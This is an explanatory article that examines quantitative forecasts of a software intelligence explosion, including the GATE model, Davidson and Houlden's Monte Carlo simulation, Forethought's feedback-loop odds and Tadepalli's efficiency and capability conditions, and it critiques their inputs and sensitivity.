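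The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks the takeoff in the model is too slow. He writes in *Comments from Ryan* that its assumptions amount to ignoring AI that works faster or better than people. In the model, AI researchers cannot speed up progress beyond what money buys, and AI cannot find faster ways to build chip factories. The website's 95th percentile scenario is much slower than the takeoff he considers most likely. Benzell and Fradkin likewise point out that AI never improves general technology in GATE, which makes the model too pessimistic in that respect.

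Potlogea and Ho take criticism from both sides as a reason to hold moderate views. But the two groups of critics are mostly talking about different periods. A lack of robots, slow adoption and limited investment matter most in the first years, while superhuman research would matter most once AI can already do a great deal. Including both sets of factors in the model would make growth slower at first and faster later, so the default path could be far too high for 2027 and too low for some later year.

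### The forecast and investment so far

The 23% forecast is for 2027, so it cannot yet be checked. But the planner's investment is already far above actual spending. The planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that the major AI companies spent roughly $200 billion on computing power in 2024, less than a hundredth as much.

This gap is strong evidence against the default path but weaker evidence against the rest of the model, because with realistic investment GATE would not predict unusually fast growth by late 2026. If effective training compute had grown tenfold a year since the start of 2025, it would not reach the level at which AI takes over new tasks until around mid-2027, and the automation share would not reach 30% until late 2028. If training compute has grown at that pace by late 2028 and economic growth is still near 3%, that will be evidence against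 GATE's link between computing power and automation as well as its planner.

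## Monte Carlo estimates that begin with fully automated AI research

GATE rules out a software intelligence explosion by design. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden studied how one might unfold in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought. Their simulation starts when an AI company has handed all its AI research to AI, and only software improves after that.

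These estimates assume that 30 equally capable AI systems replace each human researcher and that each thinks 30 times as fast, so research labor grows 900-fold. They also assume that the number of chips stays fixed and that nobody pauses the work to check for dangers or legal risks. The model does not estimate whether or when full automation will happen.

Davidson and Houlden measure how much AI progress happens in one year of the explosion. They assume that half of recent progress came from software and half from more computing power. Since only software improves in the simulation, three years of AI progress requires six years' worth of software progress. For comparison, OpenAI took about three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, and about three more to get from ChatGPT to its reasoning model o3.

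### How the simulated explosion speeds up and runs out

In the model, software has doubled once it has improved by as much as having twice as many AI researchers would be worth. Davidson and Houlden estimate that it has recently doubled every three months. Three years of AI progress is therefore 24 doublings. If full automation makes software progress eight times as fast, the first doubling takes about 11 days. After that, the length of each doubling follows from the one before:

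next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here r counts only AI labor as research effort, with the computing power for experiments held fixed. The factor is 2^(β−p), the same as in the simple loop but with p in place of λ. The best guess for λ is 0.6, and Davidson and Houlden halve it to get p = 0.3 because they attribute half of software progress to labor and half to experiments. At p = 0.3, a sudden doubling of AI labor raises the pace by 23%.

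When p is 0.3, each doubling takes 137% as long as the one before if r is 0.4, 97% as long if r is 1.2, and 86% as long if r is 3.6.

Davidson and Houlden put a ceiling on software to prevent a singularity when r is above 1. They subtract the same amount from r after every doubling, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress stops accelerating once r falls to 1. Counted in doublings, that happens a sixth of the way to the ceiling if r starts at 1.2, and halfway if it starts at 2.

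With every input at its median, the pace of software improvement peaks after about 15 doublings, at roughly 1.3 times its initial level. The first 24 doublings take a little over seven months, and the first year brings slightly more than four years of AI progress. If software had kept improving at a constant eight times its old pace, that year would still have brought four years of progress. In the median case, nearly all of the compression therefore comes from the initial speed-up rather than the feedback loop.

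Davidson and Houlden say that the assumption of a steady decline in r could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might fall much sooner if further progress requires huge experiments, or they might stay high until software is within a factor of ten of its limit.

### From evidence and judgment to ranges

The simulation draws four inputs independently:

| Input | Lowest | Median | Highest |
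|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research (r) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of extra parallel labor (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

An order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, is about a year's recent growth in effective compute, so it counts as one year of AI progress. The distance to the ceiling has a uniform distribution, so every value in its range is equally likely. The other three distributions are log-uniform, so intervals whose endpoints have the same ratio are equally likely.

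The initial speed-up rests mostly on what AI researchers expect. Five of them estimated how much such an AI would accelerate AI progress, and their answers averaged 5-fold, or 10-fold for software alone. Estimating each source of acceleration separately raised their software figure to 28-fold. Interviews about how much researchers would slow down with a tenth of the computing power led to an estimate of 21-fold. The model's equations give 15-fold. Analysis for *AI 2027* gave 5-fold for a somewhat weaker AI and 417-fold for a stronger one. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, lower than all but one of these software estimates, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found many of the easier improvements.

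For r, they start from an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition software and adjust it five times:

- They double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also makes AI more capable.
- They raise it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning.
- They lower it to 3, because the computing power for experiments no longer grows.
- They lower it to 1.7, because researchers can no longer look for easy improvements at each new scale of hardware.
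- They lower it to 1.2, because returns will probably have fallen further by 2030.

The result is close to the starting point only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. For the first adjustment, Davidson and Houlden use a factor of 2, citing small machine learning experiments that suggest 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggest 2.5. With the other steps unchanged, a factor of 1.7 would give a median r of about 1.0, and 2.5 would give about 1.5. In a later check based on a survey of AI researchers, Davidson found that tenfold more training compute would make AI researchers about 2.2 times as productive. The model's median inputs imply a factor of 4, so Davidson acknowledged that it may give too much weight to gains in capability.

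The ends of the range for r do not come from data. Davidson and Houlden divided and multiplied the median by three.

The distance to the ceiling has two parts. The first is the gap in efficiency between AI training and human learning. A human brain performs perhaps 10^24 operations in 30 years, while the first AI to automate AI research might need 10^28 for training. The AI would then be four orders of magnitude less efficient, which Davidson and Houlden widen to a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

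Estimates of the second part, how far the best possible software could surpass human learning, are mostly guesses. The brain has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data over those 30 years, far less than would be efficient for a language model of that size. Fixing this might improve efficiency by a factor of 10 to 100,000. Better learning material might add a factor of 3 to 300, freedom from the brain's physical constraints 3 to 100, and a fundamentally better learning algorithm 3 to 30. Together with three smaller factors, these guesses multiply to a gain of 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lowered the upper end to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap. Adding the first part brings the total to between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude.

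Davidson and Houlden also chose to sample r and p independently, although both contain λ. They could have drawn p and β and calculated r from them, but they argue that the evidence is about r itself. If past data suggest r = 2, a higher p should raise the estimate of β and leave r unchanged. They expect that a more sophisticated method would change the results little.

### What the 60% and the 58% measure

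In 57% of the simulation's draws, at least three years of AI progress happen within one year, and in 18%, at least ten years do. Davidson and Houlden round these to about 60% and 20% and say that readers should take at most one significant figure seriously. They also test two variants, one that includes the time needed to train each new AI and one in which AI takes over research gradually.

| Version of the model | At least 3 years in one year | At least 3 years in four months | At least 10 years in one year | At least 10 years in four months |
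|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 57% | 41% | 18% | 12% |
| With retraining time | 57% | 41% | 19% | 14% |
| With gradual automation | 59% | 48% | 32% | 24% |

In the main model, r starts above 1 in 58% of draws, so progress accelerates at first in almost the same share of draws as compress three years of progress into one. The match is a coincidence, because initial acceleration depends only on r, while compression depends on all four inputs. If the pace then held steady, software would have to improve six times as fast as before to fit three years of progress into one, and the initial speed-up exceeds six in 60% of draws.

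If the initial speed-up is 32 and r is 0.8, for example, with the other inputs at their medians, progress slows from the first doubling onward but starts so fast that three years of progress take only about seven months. This draw counts toward the 57% but not the 58%. A draw with a speed-up of 2 and an r of 1.2 counts only toward the 58%, because progress accelerates but no single year contains more than about 1.3 years of progress.

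Assuming a fixed stock of chips makes these results conservative, because the stock would probably grow and speed up research. The results also assume that nobody slows the work down, which has the opposite effect.

### How the range for r sets the odds of acceleration

For a log-uniform distribution that includes 1, a short formula gives the share of draws in which progress accelerates at first:

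share above 1 = ln(top of range) / ln(top of range / bottom of range)

For the range from 0.4 to 3.6, this is ln 3.6 / ln 9, or 58%. No simulation is necessary, and no other input affects the result.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives a different range for r, roughly 0.5 to 2, if the amount of hardware is fixed. The table compares that range with several others.

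| Range for r | Median | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 3.6 (main model) | 1.2 | 58% |
| 0.2 to 3.6 | 0.85 | 44% |
| 0.4 to 1.8 | 0.85 | 39% |
| 0.5 to 2 (Eth and Davidson) | 1 | 50% |
| 0.57 to 5.1 (gradual automation) | 1.7 | 74% |

Lowering the bottom of the range from 0.4 to 0.2 reduces the probability of acceleration to below 50%, even though every value that produces acceleration is still in the range. Halving the top instead reduces the probability slightly more. If every value between 0.4 and 3.6 were equally likely, 81% of draws would have r above 1.

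No available measurement is precise enough to show which of these ranges is right. The median is also disputed. A calculation in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* puts r below 1, because limited computing power for experiments cuts the returns by a factor of about three. If the median were 0.8 and the range still extended a factor of three in each direction, the share would be 40%.

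The 58% is therefore a restatement of a judgment about r and adds no evidence for it. The simulation is more informative about compression, where the inputs interact in ways that are hard to work out by hand.

Eth and Davidson themselves put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at between 30% and 60%, provided that hardware stays constant and society does not intervene. They hesitated to publish the figure because they did not want readers to give it too much weight.

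### How uncertain is the ceiling?

The range for the ceiling has drawn the sharpest criticism. One critic asked why a better learning algorithm should improve on the brain's by a factor of 3 to 30 rather than 300 or 3 million, when known physics hardly constrains the answer. The critic also worried that a long paper with equations and a Monte Carlo simulation would lead readers to overestimate the evidence behind it.

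Davidson largely accepted the first point. The figures came from asking various people how learning could become more efficient and how large they guessed the gains would be. The factor for a better learning algorithm was a catch-all for other improvements and was especially poorly grounded. Davidson agreed that the true uncertainty is much larger than the simulation's range, and that a wider range would make very large explosions more likely. But Davidson did not consider this a flaw in the model, since nobody knows how far software can improve and a forecast should reflect that uncertainty.

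Davidson also argued that the estimate is still somewhat informative. Ten orders of magnitude would far exceed any measured gain in the efficiency of AI training, so r could well fall below 1 before software improves that much. A commenter replied that those measurements track how much less computing power developers need to reach a fixed level of ability, whereas the ceiling concerns how much more capable AI can become with a fixed amount of computing power, and that gain may be larger. Davidson agreed that this weakened the case against a high ceiling.

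In response, Davidson raised the upper limit on gains beyond human learning from 10 orders of magnitude to 16 and ran the simulation again. The share of draws with three years of progress in one year barely changed. The share with ten years rose by about ten percentage points, and the share with more than 15 years of progress in four months went from almost zero to about 10%.

This pattern follows from the ceiling on progress. Even the lowest ceiling leaves room for six years of progress, so it rarely prevents three. But 40% of draws from the original range, and 25% from the wider range, have a ceiling below ten years, which rules out ten years of progress whatever the other inputs are. The ceiling also prevents any draw in the main model from containing more than 16 years of progress. Davidson and Houlden conclude that 30 years of progress in one year would require either a far higher ceiling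 or a major change in how AI works, but their choice of range already guarantees that result.

Davidson widened the range for the limit only upward. If the limit is unknown, it could also be closer than six orders of magnitude, which could reduce the three-year result as well.

### Training time and gradual automation

Developers currently need months to train a leading AI system. If every new generation took that long, AI systems that do research could not improve themselves very quickly. Eth and Davidson argue that this would probably delay an explosion without preventing it, because developers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, for example, they could finish a run in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better AI.

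If each training run takes a fraction k as long as the one before, infinitely many runs take a total of 1/(1−k) times as long as the first. If the first run takes two months, the total is 20 months at k = 0.9 and 8 months at k = 0.75. Davidson estimated that retraining would lengthen the time from full automation to superhuman AI by a factor of one to three.

This argument requires runs to become arbitrarily short. At k = 0.75, the tenth run would last less than five days and the twentieth about six hours. Ord considers it highly unlikely that developers could shorten the cycle indefinitely, as a singularity would require. If no run could take less than a week, the runs in this example would stop getting shorter after about seven months. AI could still improve very quickly, with a new generation every week. If each generation improved on the last by the same proportion, growth would be exponential,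 but the growth rate would no longer rise.

The retraining variant includes this trade-off without setting a minimum training time. Whenever the pace of software progress doubles, training time has to halve, and it takes one extra doubling of software to offset this. If the pace would otherwise have doubled after five software doublings, it now takes six. The results hardly change, partly because developers can train for longer when progress slows, which makes the slowdown gentler too.

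A minimum training time would matter most in the fastest draws. With median inputs, the pace never rises much above its initial level, so training runs barely need to get shorter. If r starts at 2.4, the pace in this variant eventually rises more than thirtyfold, and a two-month run would have to be shortened to about two days. Ord's objection therefore applies much more to the 19% estimate for ten years of progress than to the 57% estimate for three years.

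The gradual variant starts before full automation. AI speeds up software research by only 10% at first, then by more over five years until it reaches the full speed-up. The share of draws with ten years of progress in one year nearly doubles, from 18% to 32%, even though AI uses up many of the easy improvements along the way.

The reason is that Davidson and Houlden also changed the inputs. The main model lowers r and the ceiling to account for the improvements that researchers will make before full automation. The gradual variant simulates those improvements, so it omits both reductions. The median r rises to 1.7, which increases the share of draws with r above 1 from 58% to 74%. The ceiling is 9 to 19 orders of magnitude away, so 90% of draws have room for ten years of progress, up from 60%. Davidson says that with unchanged inputs, the gradual variant would produce a slower takeoff than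 the main model. The increase to 32% therefore comes from the new ranges and is not evidence that gradual automation makes an explosion larger.

### Forethought's odds for the three feedback loops

Software is only one of the ways in which AI could speed up its own development. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a short research note, also considers chip technology, where AI designs better chips, and chip production, where AI and robots build more of them. It gives the probability that each feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself:

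| Feedback loop | Estimated r | Probability of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 1, possibly slightly higher | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Comfortably above 1 | About 65% |
| Chip production | Robustly above 1 | About 80% |

These probabilities are judgments rather than shares of simulation draws. They can be compared with the 58%, which also concerns acceleration, but not with the 57%, which concerns the amount of progress in a year. For software, the judgment is a little more cautious than the range of 0.4 to 3.6 implies, although the note cites that range.

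The estimate for chip technology starts from the r of about 5 that Davidson and colleagues use in their threshold formula. Forethought lowers this to 3 so that it counts only human research labor, then doubles it to 6 because more computing power also makes AI more capable. It then reduces the figure to 4 because ideas become harder to find. Although 4 is high, the probability is only 65%, mainly because experts think current chip technology is approaching physical limits.

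The argument for chip production hardly depends on research. Machines that build more machines give an r of about 1, as fully automated production does in the threshold formula, and any improvement in the robots raises r further. Scarce raw materials could lower r, but innovation has more than made up for such scarcity in the past.

When several loops operate together, their r values add, much as the terms of the threshold formula do. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology combined, and at about 90% for all three loops. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one was strong enough on its own would be 83% for the first two and 97% for all three. Forethought's estimates are lower because it expects the loops to tend to succeed or fail together. For example, all three would be weaker if greater intelligence did little to help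 research.

The loops also run at very different speeds. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, AI will probably take over software research first, where the main delay is the time it takes to train new models. Chip production will probably be automated last and has the longest delays, because companies have to build new factories. The loop most likely to sustain acceleration is therefore also likely to be the slowest to start. These odds leave out regulation and other human obstacles, which Forethought says would make acceleration less likely.

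## A Monte Carlo estimate based on current AI progress

Davidson and Houlden start their simulation after AI has taken over all AI research. Tadepalli, of the research institute GovAI, asks whether AI is already improving fast enough to lead to a software intelligence explosion. Tadepalli's model lets people keep a share of the research tasks forever. With inputs based mostly on recent data, AI progress eventually keeps accelerating in 49% of 200,000 draws.

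### Two kinds of improvement

The simple loop treats all research labor as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. To avoid this, the model separates two kinds of improvement. Efficiency is the amount of research AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already perform. Capability is the automation share f, the share of research tasks AI can perform.

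The model distinguishes efficiency from capability in an unusual way. It treats better work on a task as equivalent to more work on it, so an AI that learns to write better code at the same cost counts as more efficient. Capability rises only when AI becomes able to do a new task.

An example shows why research needs both. Suppose a company has 100 human researchers, σ between tasks is 0.5, and the company divides the tasks between people and AI to maximize research output. The table gives total output as the number of human researchers who would produce the same amount on their own.

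| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labor worth 1,000 researchers | AI labor worth 100,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 364 | 400 |
| 90% | 1,099 | 9,250 |
| 99% | 1,100 | 92,600 |

If AI can do only half of the tasks, a hundredfold increase in AI labor raises output by 10%, because the tasks left to humans limit output. If AI labor is worth only 1,000 researchers, raising the share of tasks it can do from 90% to 99% barely raises output, because the company still has 1,100 researchers' worth of labor in total and the same AI labor is spread over more tasks. Both improvements together raise output about 250-fold.

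### Two conditions for an explosion

In the model, both improvements depend on the level of technology, A. AI labor grows in proportion to A^η, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ). As that share shrinks, the ceiling that human tasks place on research rises in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)). In the long run, research output can grow only as fast as the slower of AI labor and the ceiling. An explosion therefore requires both to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas:

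r_E = λη/β > 1

r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

The subscripts in r_E and r_C stand for efficiency and capability. If both values are above 1, technology reaches infinity at a finite date. If r_E is below 1, AI labor grows too slowly for this to happen, no matter how many tasks AI can do. Scarce human labor eventually limits progress if r_C is below 1, however cheap AI becomes.

Technology has no natural unit, so nobody can measure η or μ directly. But if research effort and technology have both grown at steady rates, the two returns become ratios of growth rates, just as r does, and the unknown quantities cancel:

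r_E = g_ν / g_R

r_C = k s g_h / ((1−σ) g_R)

Here g_ν is the growth rate of efficiency, g_R is the growth rate of research labor, and k s g_h is the rate at which better software shrinks the share of human-only tasks. All growth rates are in log points a year (the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor), so something that doubles every year grows by 0.69 log points a year.

### How time horizons become a rate of automation

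No public data set lists all AI research tasks and records which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli infers the rate of automation from time horizons. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI systems attempt the same tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). A system's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the system is likely to succeed half the time. METR (2026) found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is 1.93 log points a year.

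Four assumptions connect this trend to automation. First, task length is the only measure of difficulty. Second, an AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. Third, each task counts in proportion to the hours it takes. Fourth, task lengths have a Pareto tail, so for T above a certain length, the share of working hours in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k).

With k = 1.31, doubling T leaves 40% as many hours of work in tasks longer than T. Each doubling of the horizon therefore automates 60% of the remaining work, whether the horizon goes from 4 to 8 hours or from 400 to 800. If the horizon grows at the rate g_h, the human-only share shrinks at the rate k g_h. Part of the horizon's growth came from larger training runs, which would not be possible with a fixed stock of chips, so Tadepalli counts only the share due to software, s = 0.46. Software progress alone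 then shrinks the remaining human work by k s g_h = 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93 = 1.16 log points a year, or about 69%.

The evidence for the Pareto tail is thin. The estimate of k comes from 96 tasks with measured human times, of which only 15 take longer than four hours, where the fitted tail begins. In a true Pareto tail, k would be about the same wherever the fit began, but in these data it is 0.52 for tasks above one hour, 0.73 above two hours and 1.31 above four. The longest measured task takes 18.5 hours, but some research projects last months. Leaving out such projects probably makes long tasks look rarer than they are, which raises the estimate of k. METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the length of the others.

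Even so, a lower k would not easily overturn the result. With the other inputs at their baselines, k would have to be below 0.38 for r_C to fall below 1. Each doubling of the horizon would then automate less than 23% of the remaining work.

The assumption that AI can do every task up to a certain length is also only an approximation. OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close in length to its horizon, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that tasks of 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks of 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best systems passed through this easy range after 2023, so the growth rate since then may overstate how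 fast horizons will grow later.

Errors in the horizons matter less, because only their growth rate enters r_C. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the horizons were much less certain than the doubling time. Naam finds that METR-based horizons are far longer than those on real work at OpenAI and Google, which would not affect r_C if the ratio stayed constant. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. At the baseline values, r_C falls below 1 if the horizon takes longer than about 15 months to double.

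A more serious possibility is that some research tasks are hard for AI regardless of length. METR's original tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. For METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also tested work that requires judgment, such as designing new evaluations of AI (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If AI never became able to do such tasks, the human-only share would stop shrinking and the capability condition would fail, however long the horizon became.

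Data from Anthropic allow a rough check of the horizon method. Chan and colleagues cite the company's report that by August 2026, AI was completing 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The remaining share of the work fell from 99% to 74%, a rate of 0.70 log points a year. The horizon method gives a rate of 2.5, before removing the part due to larger training runs. With 0.70 instead, r_C would be 0.96, just below the threshold. This is weak evidence, because it covers five months at one company and the pace could rise once automation is further along. But it suggests that the horizon method may considerably overstate the speed of automation.

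### The six inputs

| Input | Baseline | Range | Distribution | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency (g_ν) | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | Log-normal | Four studies of AI software |
| Growth of research labor (g_R) | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | Log-uniform | Staff numbers at leading AI companies |
| Growth of time horizons (g_h) | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | Log-normal | METR's trend since 2023 |
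| Software's share of horizon growth (s) | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | Uniform | Estimates of progress in software and computing power |
| Tail index of task lengths (k) | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | Log-uniform | METR's human-timed tasks |
| Substitution between tasks (σ) | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | Uniform | The default in GATE, with a range extended down to 0 |

The logarithm of a log-normal input follows a bell curve, and the ranges given for these two inputs contain 95% of draws. The value of σ comes from models of the whole economy, because nobody has estimated it for tasks within AI research.

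The baseline for efficiency is 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. For capability it is (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93)/(0.39 × 0.86), or about 3.45 with unrounded inputs. Each doubling of cumulative research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to sustain progress, and raises the ceiling from human tasks about 11-fold.

Both ratios are above 1, so the best estimates produce a slow explosion. The smaller ratio determines how quickly progress eventually accelerates. At a ratio of 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research, after allowing for duplicated work, raises the growth rate of technology by only about 5%. In the simple loop with λ = 1, the time for technology to reach infinity would be about 23 times its first doubling time, compared with 7.7 times at r = 1.25.

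### What the 200,000 draws show

The simulation draws the six inputs independently and calculates both ratios for each draw.

| | Capability fast enough (r_C > 1) | Capability too slow |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency fast enough (r_E > 1) | 49% | 7% |
| Efficiency too slow | 37% | 7% |

Efficiency is fast enough in 56% of draws and capability in 85%. The median r_E is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The median r_C is 2.01, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The median r_C is well below the baseline of 3.45 because the ranges for k and σ extend much further below their baselines than above them.

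Each ratio has a median above 1, but the smaller of the two in each draw has a median of 0.99. A draw must meet both conditions, so a smaller share of draws passes than would under either condition alone.

Tadepalli chose the distributions to cover the published evidence and thinks the data are too noisy to support a precise probability. Efficiency is the lower of the two ratios in 80% of draws, which is a more robust result because g_R appears in both denominators and cancels out of the comparison.

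From this result, Tadepalli concludes that a government trying to prevent an explosion could focus on slowing efficiency gains. At the baseline, lowering r_E by about 6% would be enough. But if r_E is 2, efficiency growth would have to fall by half, so a policy designed around the baseline could be far too weak.

### Which inputs drive the result

Tadepalli uses Sobol indices to find out which inputs matter most. An input's Sobol index is the share of the uncertainty about an outcome, measured as variance, that would disappear on average if researchers learned that input exactly. For an event that occurs in a share p of draws, the variance is p(1−p), which is largest when p is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain.

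Suppose an explosion occurs in half of all draws, but in 80% of draws where a certain input is high and 20% where it is low. The variance is 0.25 overall and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 within each group. Learning whether the input is high or low therefore reduces the variance by 0.09, so the index is 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36.

| Input | Sobol index |
|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 0.45 |
| Growth of research labor | 0.11 |
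| Tail index of task lengths | 0.02 |
| Substitution between tasks | 0.02 |
| Software's share of horizon growth | 0.01 |
| Growth of time horizons | 0.00 |
| All inputs except efficiency growth, learned together | 0.24 |

Explosive growth occurs in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Learning efficiency growth alone would remove about twice as much uncertainty as learning all the other inputs together. These two shares of the uncertainty add up to 0.69, and the remaining 0.31 disappears only when researchers know both efficiency growth and the other inputs.

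The indices also depend on the chosen ranges. Growth in time horizons has an index of zero partly because its range is narrow. METR's estimate is 1.29 log points a year if the trend starts in 2019 and 2.86 if it starts in 2024, both outside the range. But neither would change which condition is harder to meet, since r_C would be about 2.3 and 5.1, respectively.

### Why substitution matters so little here

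In the model of Jones and Tonetti, a modest change in σ can decide whether growth explodes. Here its index is only 0.02. One reason is that σ does not appear in r_E, the ratio that more often falls below 1. It affects r_C, but even at σ = 0, where tasks cannot make up for one another at all, the other baselines give

r_C = 1.16 / 0.86 = 1.35

At σ = 0, halving the human-only share doubles the ceiling on research. The assumed rate of automation, 69% a year, is fast enough to keep that ceiling rising even without substitution. In Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario, the rate is about 4%. At that rate, r_C would be only about 0.12, and σ would have to exceed 0.95 to bring r_C above 1. Substitution is therefore unimportant only if time horizons are a good guide to how fast AI takes over research.

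σ affects the share of explosions even though its index is only 0.02. In a rough calculation with the same distributions, about 35% of draws produce an explosion if σ is fixed at 0, and about 56% do if it is fixed at 0.83. The index is low because the outcome of a draw is still very uncertain at either value.

### Four estimates of efficiency growth

The result depends mostly on efficiency growth, and the 0.92 used for it is a weighted average of four estimates. Tadepalli gives half of the weight to a study of the price of running AI, because efficiency in the model concerns the computing power needed to run AI researchers. The other three studies cover the computing power needed to train AI, and each gets a sixth of the weight.

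The table shows what each estimate would imply on its own. The last column is a rough calculation that uses each study's margin of error and keeps the same range for research labor.

| What the study measures | Log points a year | r_E | Share of draws with r_E above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open-weight models at a fixed test score, after removing hardware gains | 1.17 | 1.36 | 74% |
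| Computing power to train language models to a fixed performance | 0.99 | 1.15 | 66% |
| Computing power to train image recognition to a fixed performance | 0.92 | 1.07 | 55% |
| Training gains that do not depend on the size of the training run | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0% |
| Weighted average | 0.92 | 1.07 | 56% |

These shares are upper limits on the share of explosions, because capability must also be fast enough.

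How the estimates are weighted and averaged can also determine whether the baseline r_E is above or below the threshold of 1. Equal weights would give an efficiency growth rate of 0.79 and an r_E of 0.92, with about 42% of draws above 1. Dropping the lowest estimate and keeping the relative weights of the others would give an r_E of 1.26. A weighted geometric mean, which is more sensitive to very low values, would give 0.83. None of these choices is obviously unreasonable.

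The simulation does not fully reflect this disagreement, because the spread of its distribution is the average of the studies' margins of error and does not increase when the studies disagree. As a result, 95% of draws fall between 0.42 and 2.02, and a rate as low as 0.09 practically never occurs. Rates that low would occur if each draw came from a single study, chosen at random with the same weights. The share of draws with r_E above 1 would hardly change, at about 57%, but a sixth of all draws would have no chance of an explosion.

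The first estimate comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which tracked the cost of running AI models on standard tests between April 2024 and November 2025. The estimate uses GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The paper looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because competition keeps their prices close to the cost of running them. The price of a given score fell 4.6-fold a year. Adjusting for cheaper hardware leaves a 3.22-fold annual gain, or 1.17 log points, with a 90% interval from 1.54-fold to 6.75-fold.

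That figure covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. When Gundlach and colleagues include all open-weight models, the price of a given score falls only 1.2-fold a year. Cheaper hardware alone would have lowered it more, so the adjusted factor is 0.85 and the data show no gain from better algorithms. On a mathematics test, the factor is 3.28 for the best models and 1.86 for all models, and the second figure would give an r_E of 0.72. Using only the best models makes sense because an AI company would use the most efficient ones available, while other developers may care more about speed or other abilities. But this selection also removes many of the models that show no progress.

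Some of the fall in cost may also depend on growing computing power. Gundlach and colleagues count distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one, as algorithmic progress. Distillation makes AI cheaper to run, but someone first has to train the large model. With a fixed stock of chips, developers could not keep gaining efficiency by training ever larger models for small ones to imitate.

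The lowest estimate raises the same issue for training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes experiments that retrained older types of AI with and without particular innovations. The largest gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older design for processing text, with transformers, the design behind current language models. The paper reports that this change cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.9 at a modest level of performance and 29 at a higher one, so its benefit grew with the size of the training run. Efficiency rose 6,930-fold in total between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run account for a factor of 2,700, and the remaining factor of 2.6 works out at 0.09 log points a year.

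Excluding every scale-dependent gain probably goes too far. If developers found a better design while the number of chips was fixed, they would still get whatever benefit it offered at their current scale. But Davidson thinks it's possible that much of software progress depends on algorithms that become useful only at new scales. If so, progress would be much slower without more computing power, and the estimates based on total gains would be too high for a software intelligence explosion.

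Slow algorithmic progress would also weaken the capability condition. The baseline for s is estimated algorithmic progress (1.27 log points a year) divided by the sum of that progress and growth in training compute (1.50 log points a year). If algorithmic progress were only 0.09 log points a year, s would be 0.06 and r_C about 0.43, so both conditions would fail. But the simulation draws s and efficiency growth independently. Linking them would make the two conditions hold or fail together more often.

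### Research inputs that the model leaves out

The model counts computing power only as a way to run AI researchers. It leaves out the chips needed for experiments, although a shortage of them could stop an explosion even if both conditions held. Tadepalli partly accounts for this with the upper end of the range for g_R, 1.15, which counts computing power for experiments as a research input. At that value, the baseline r_E is 0.80, and only about 29% of draws have an r_E above 1. Davidson argues that the recent twofold speedup at Anthropic rules out the strictest views about this bottleneck, but that a shortage could still slow progress later.

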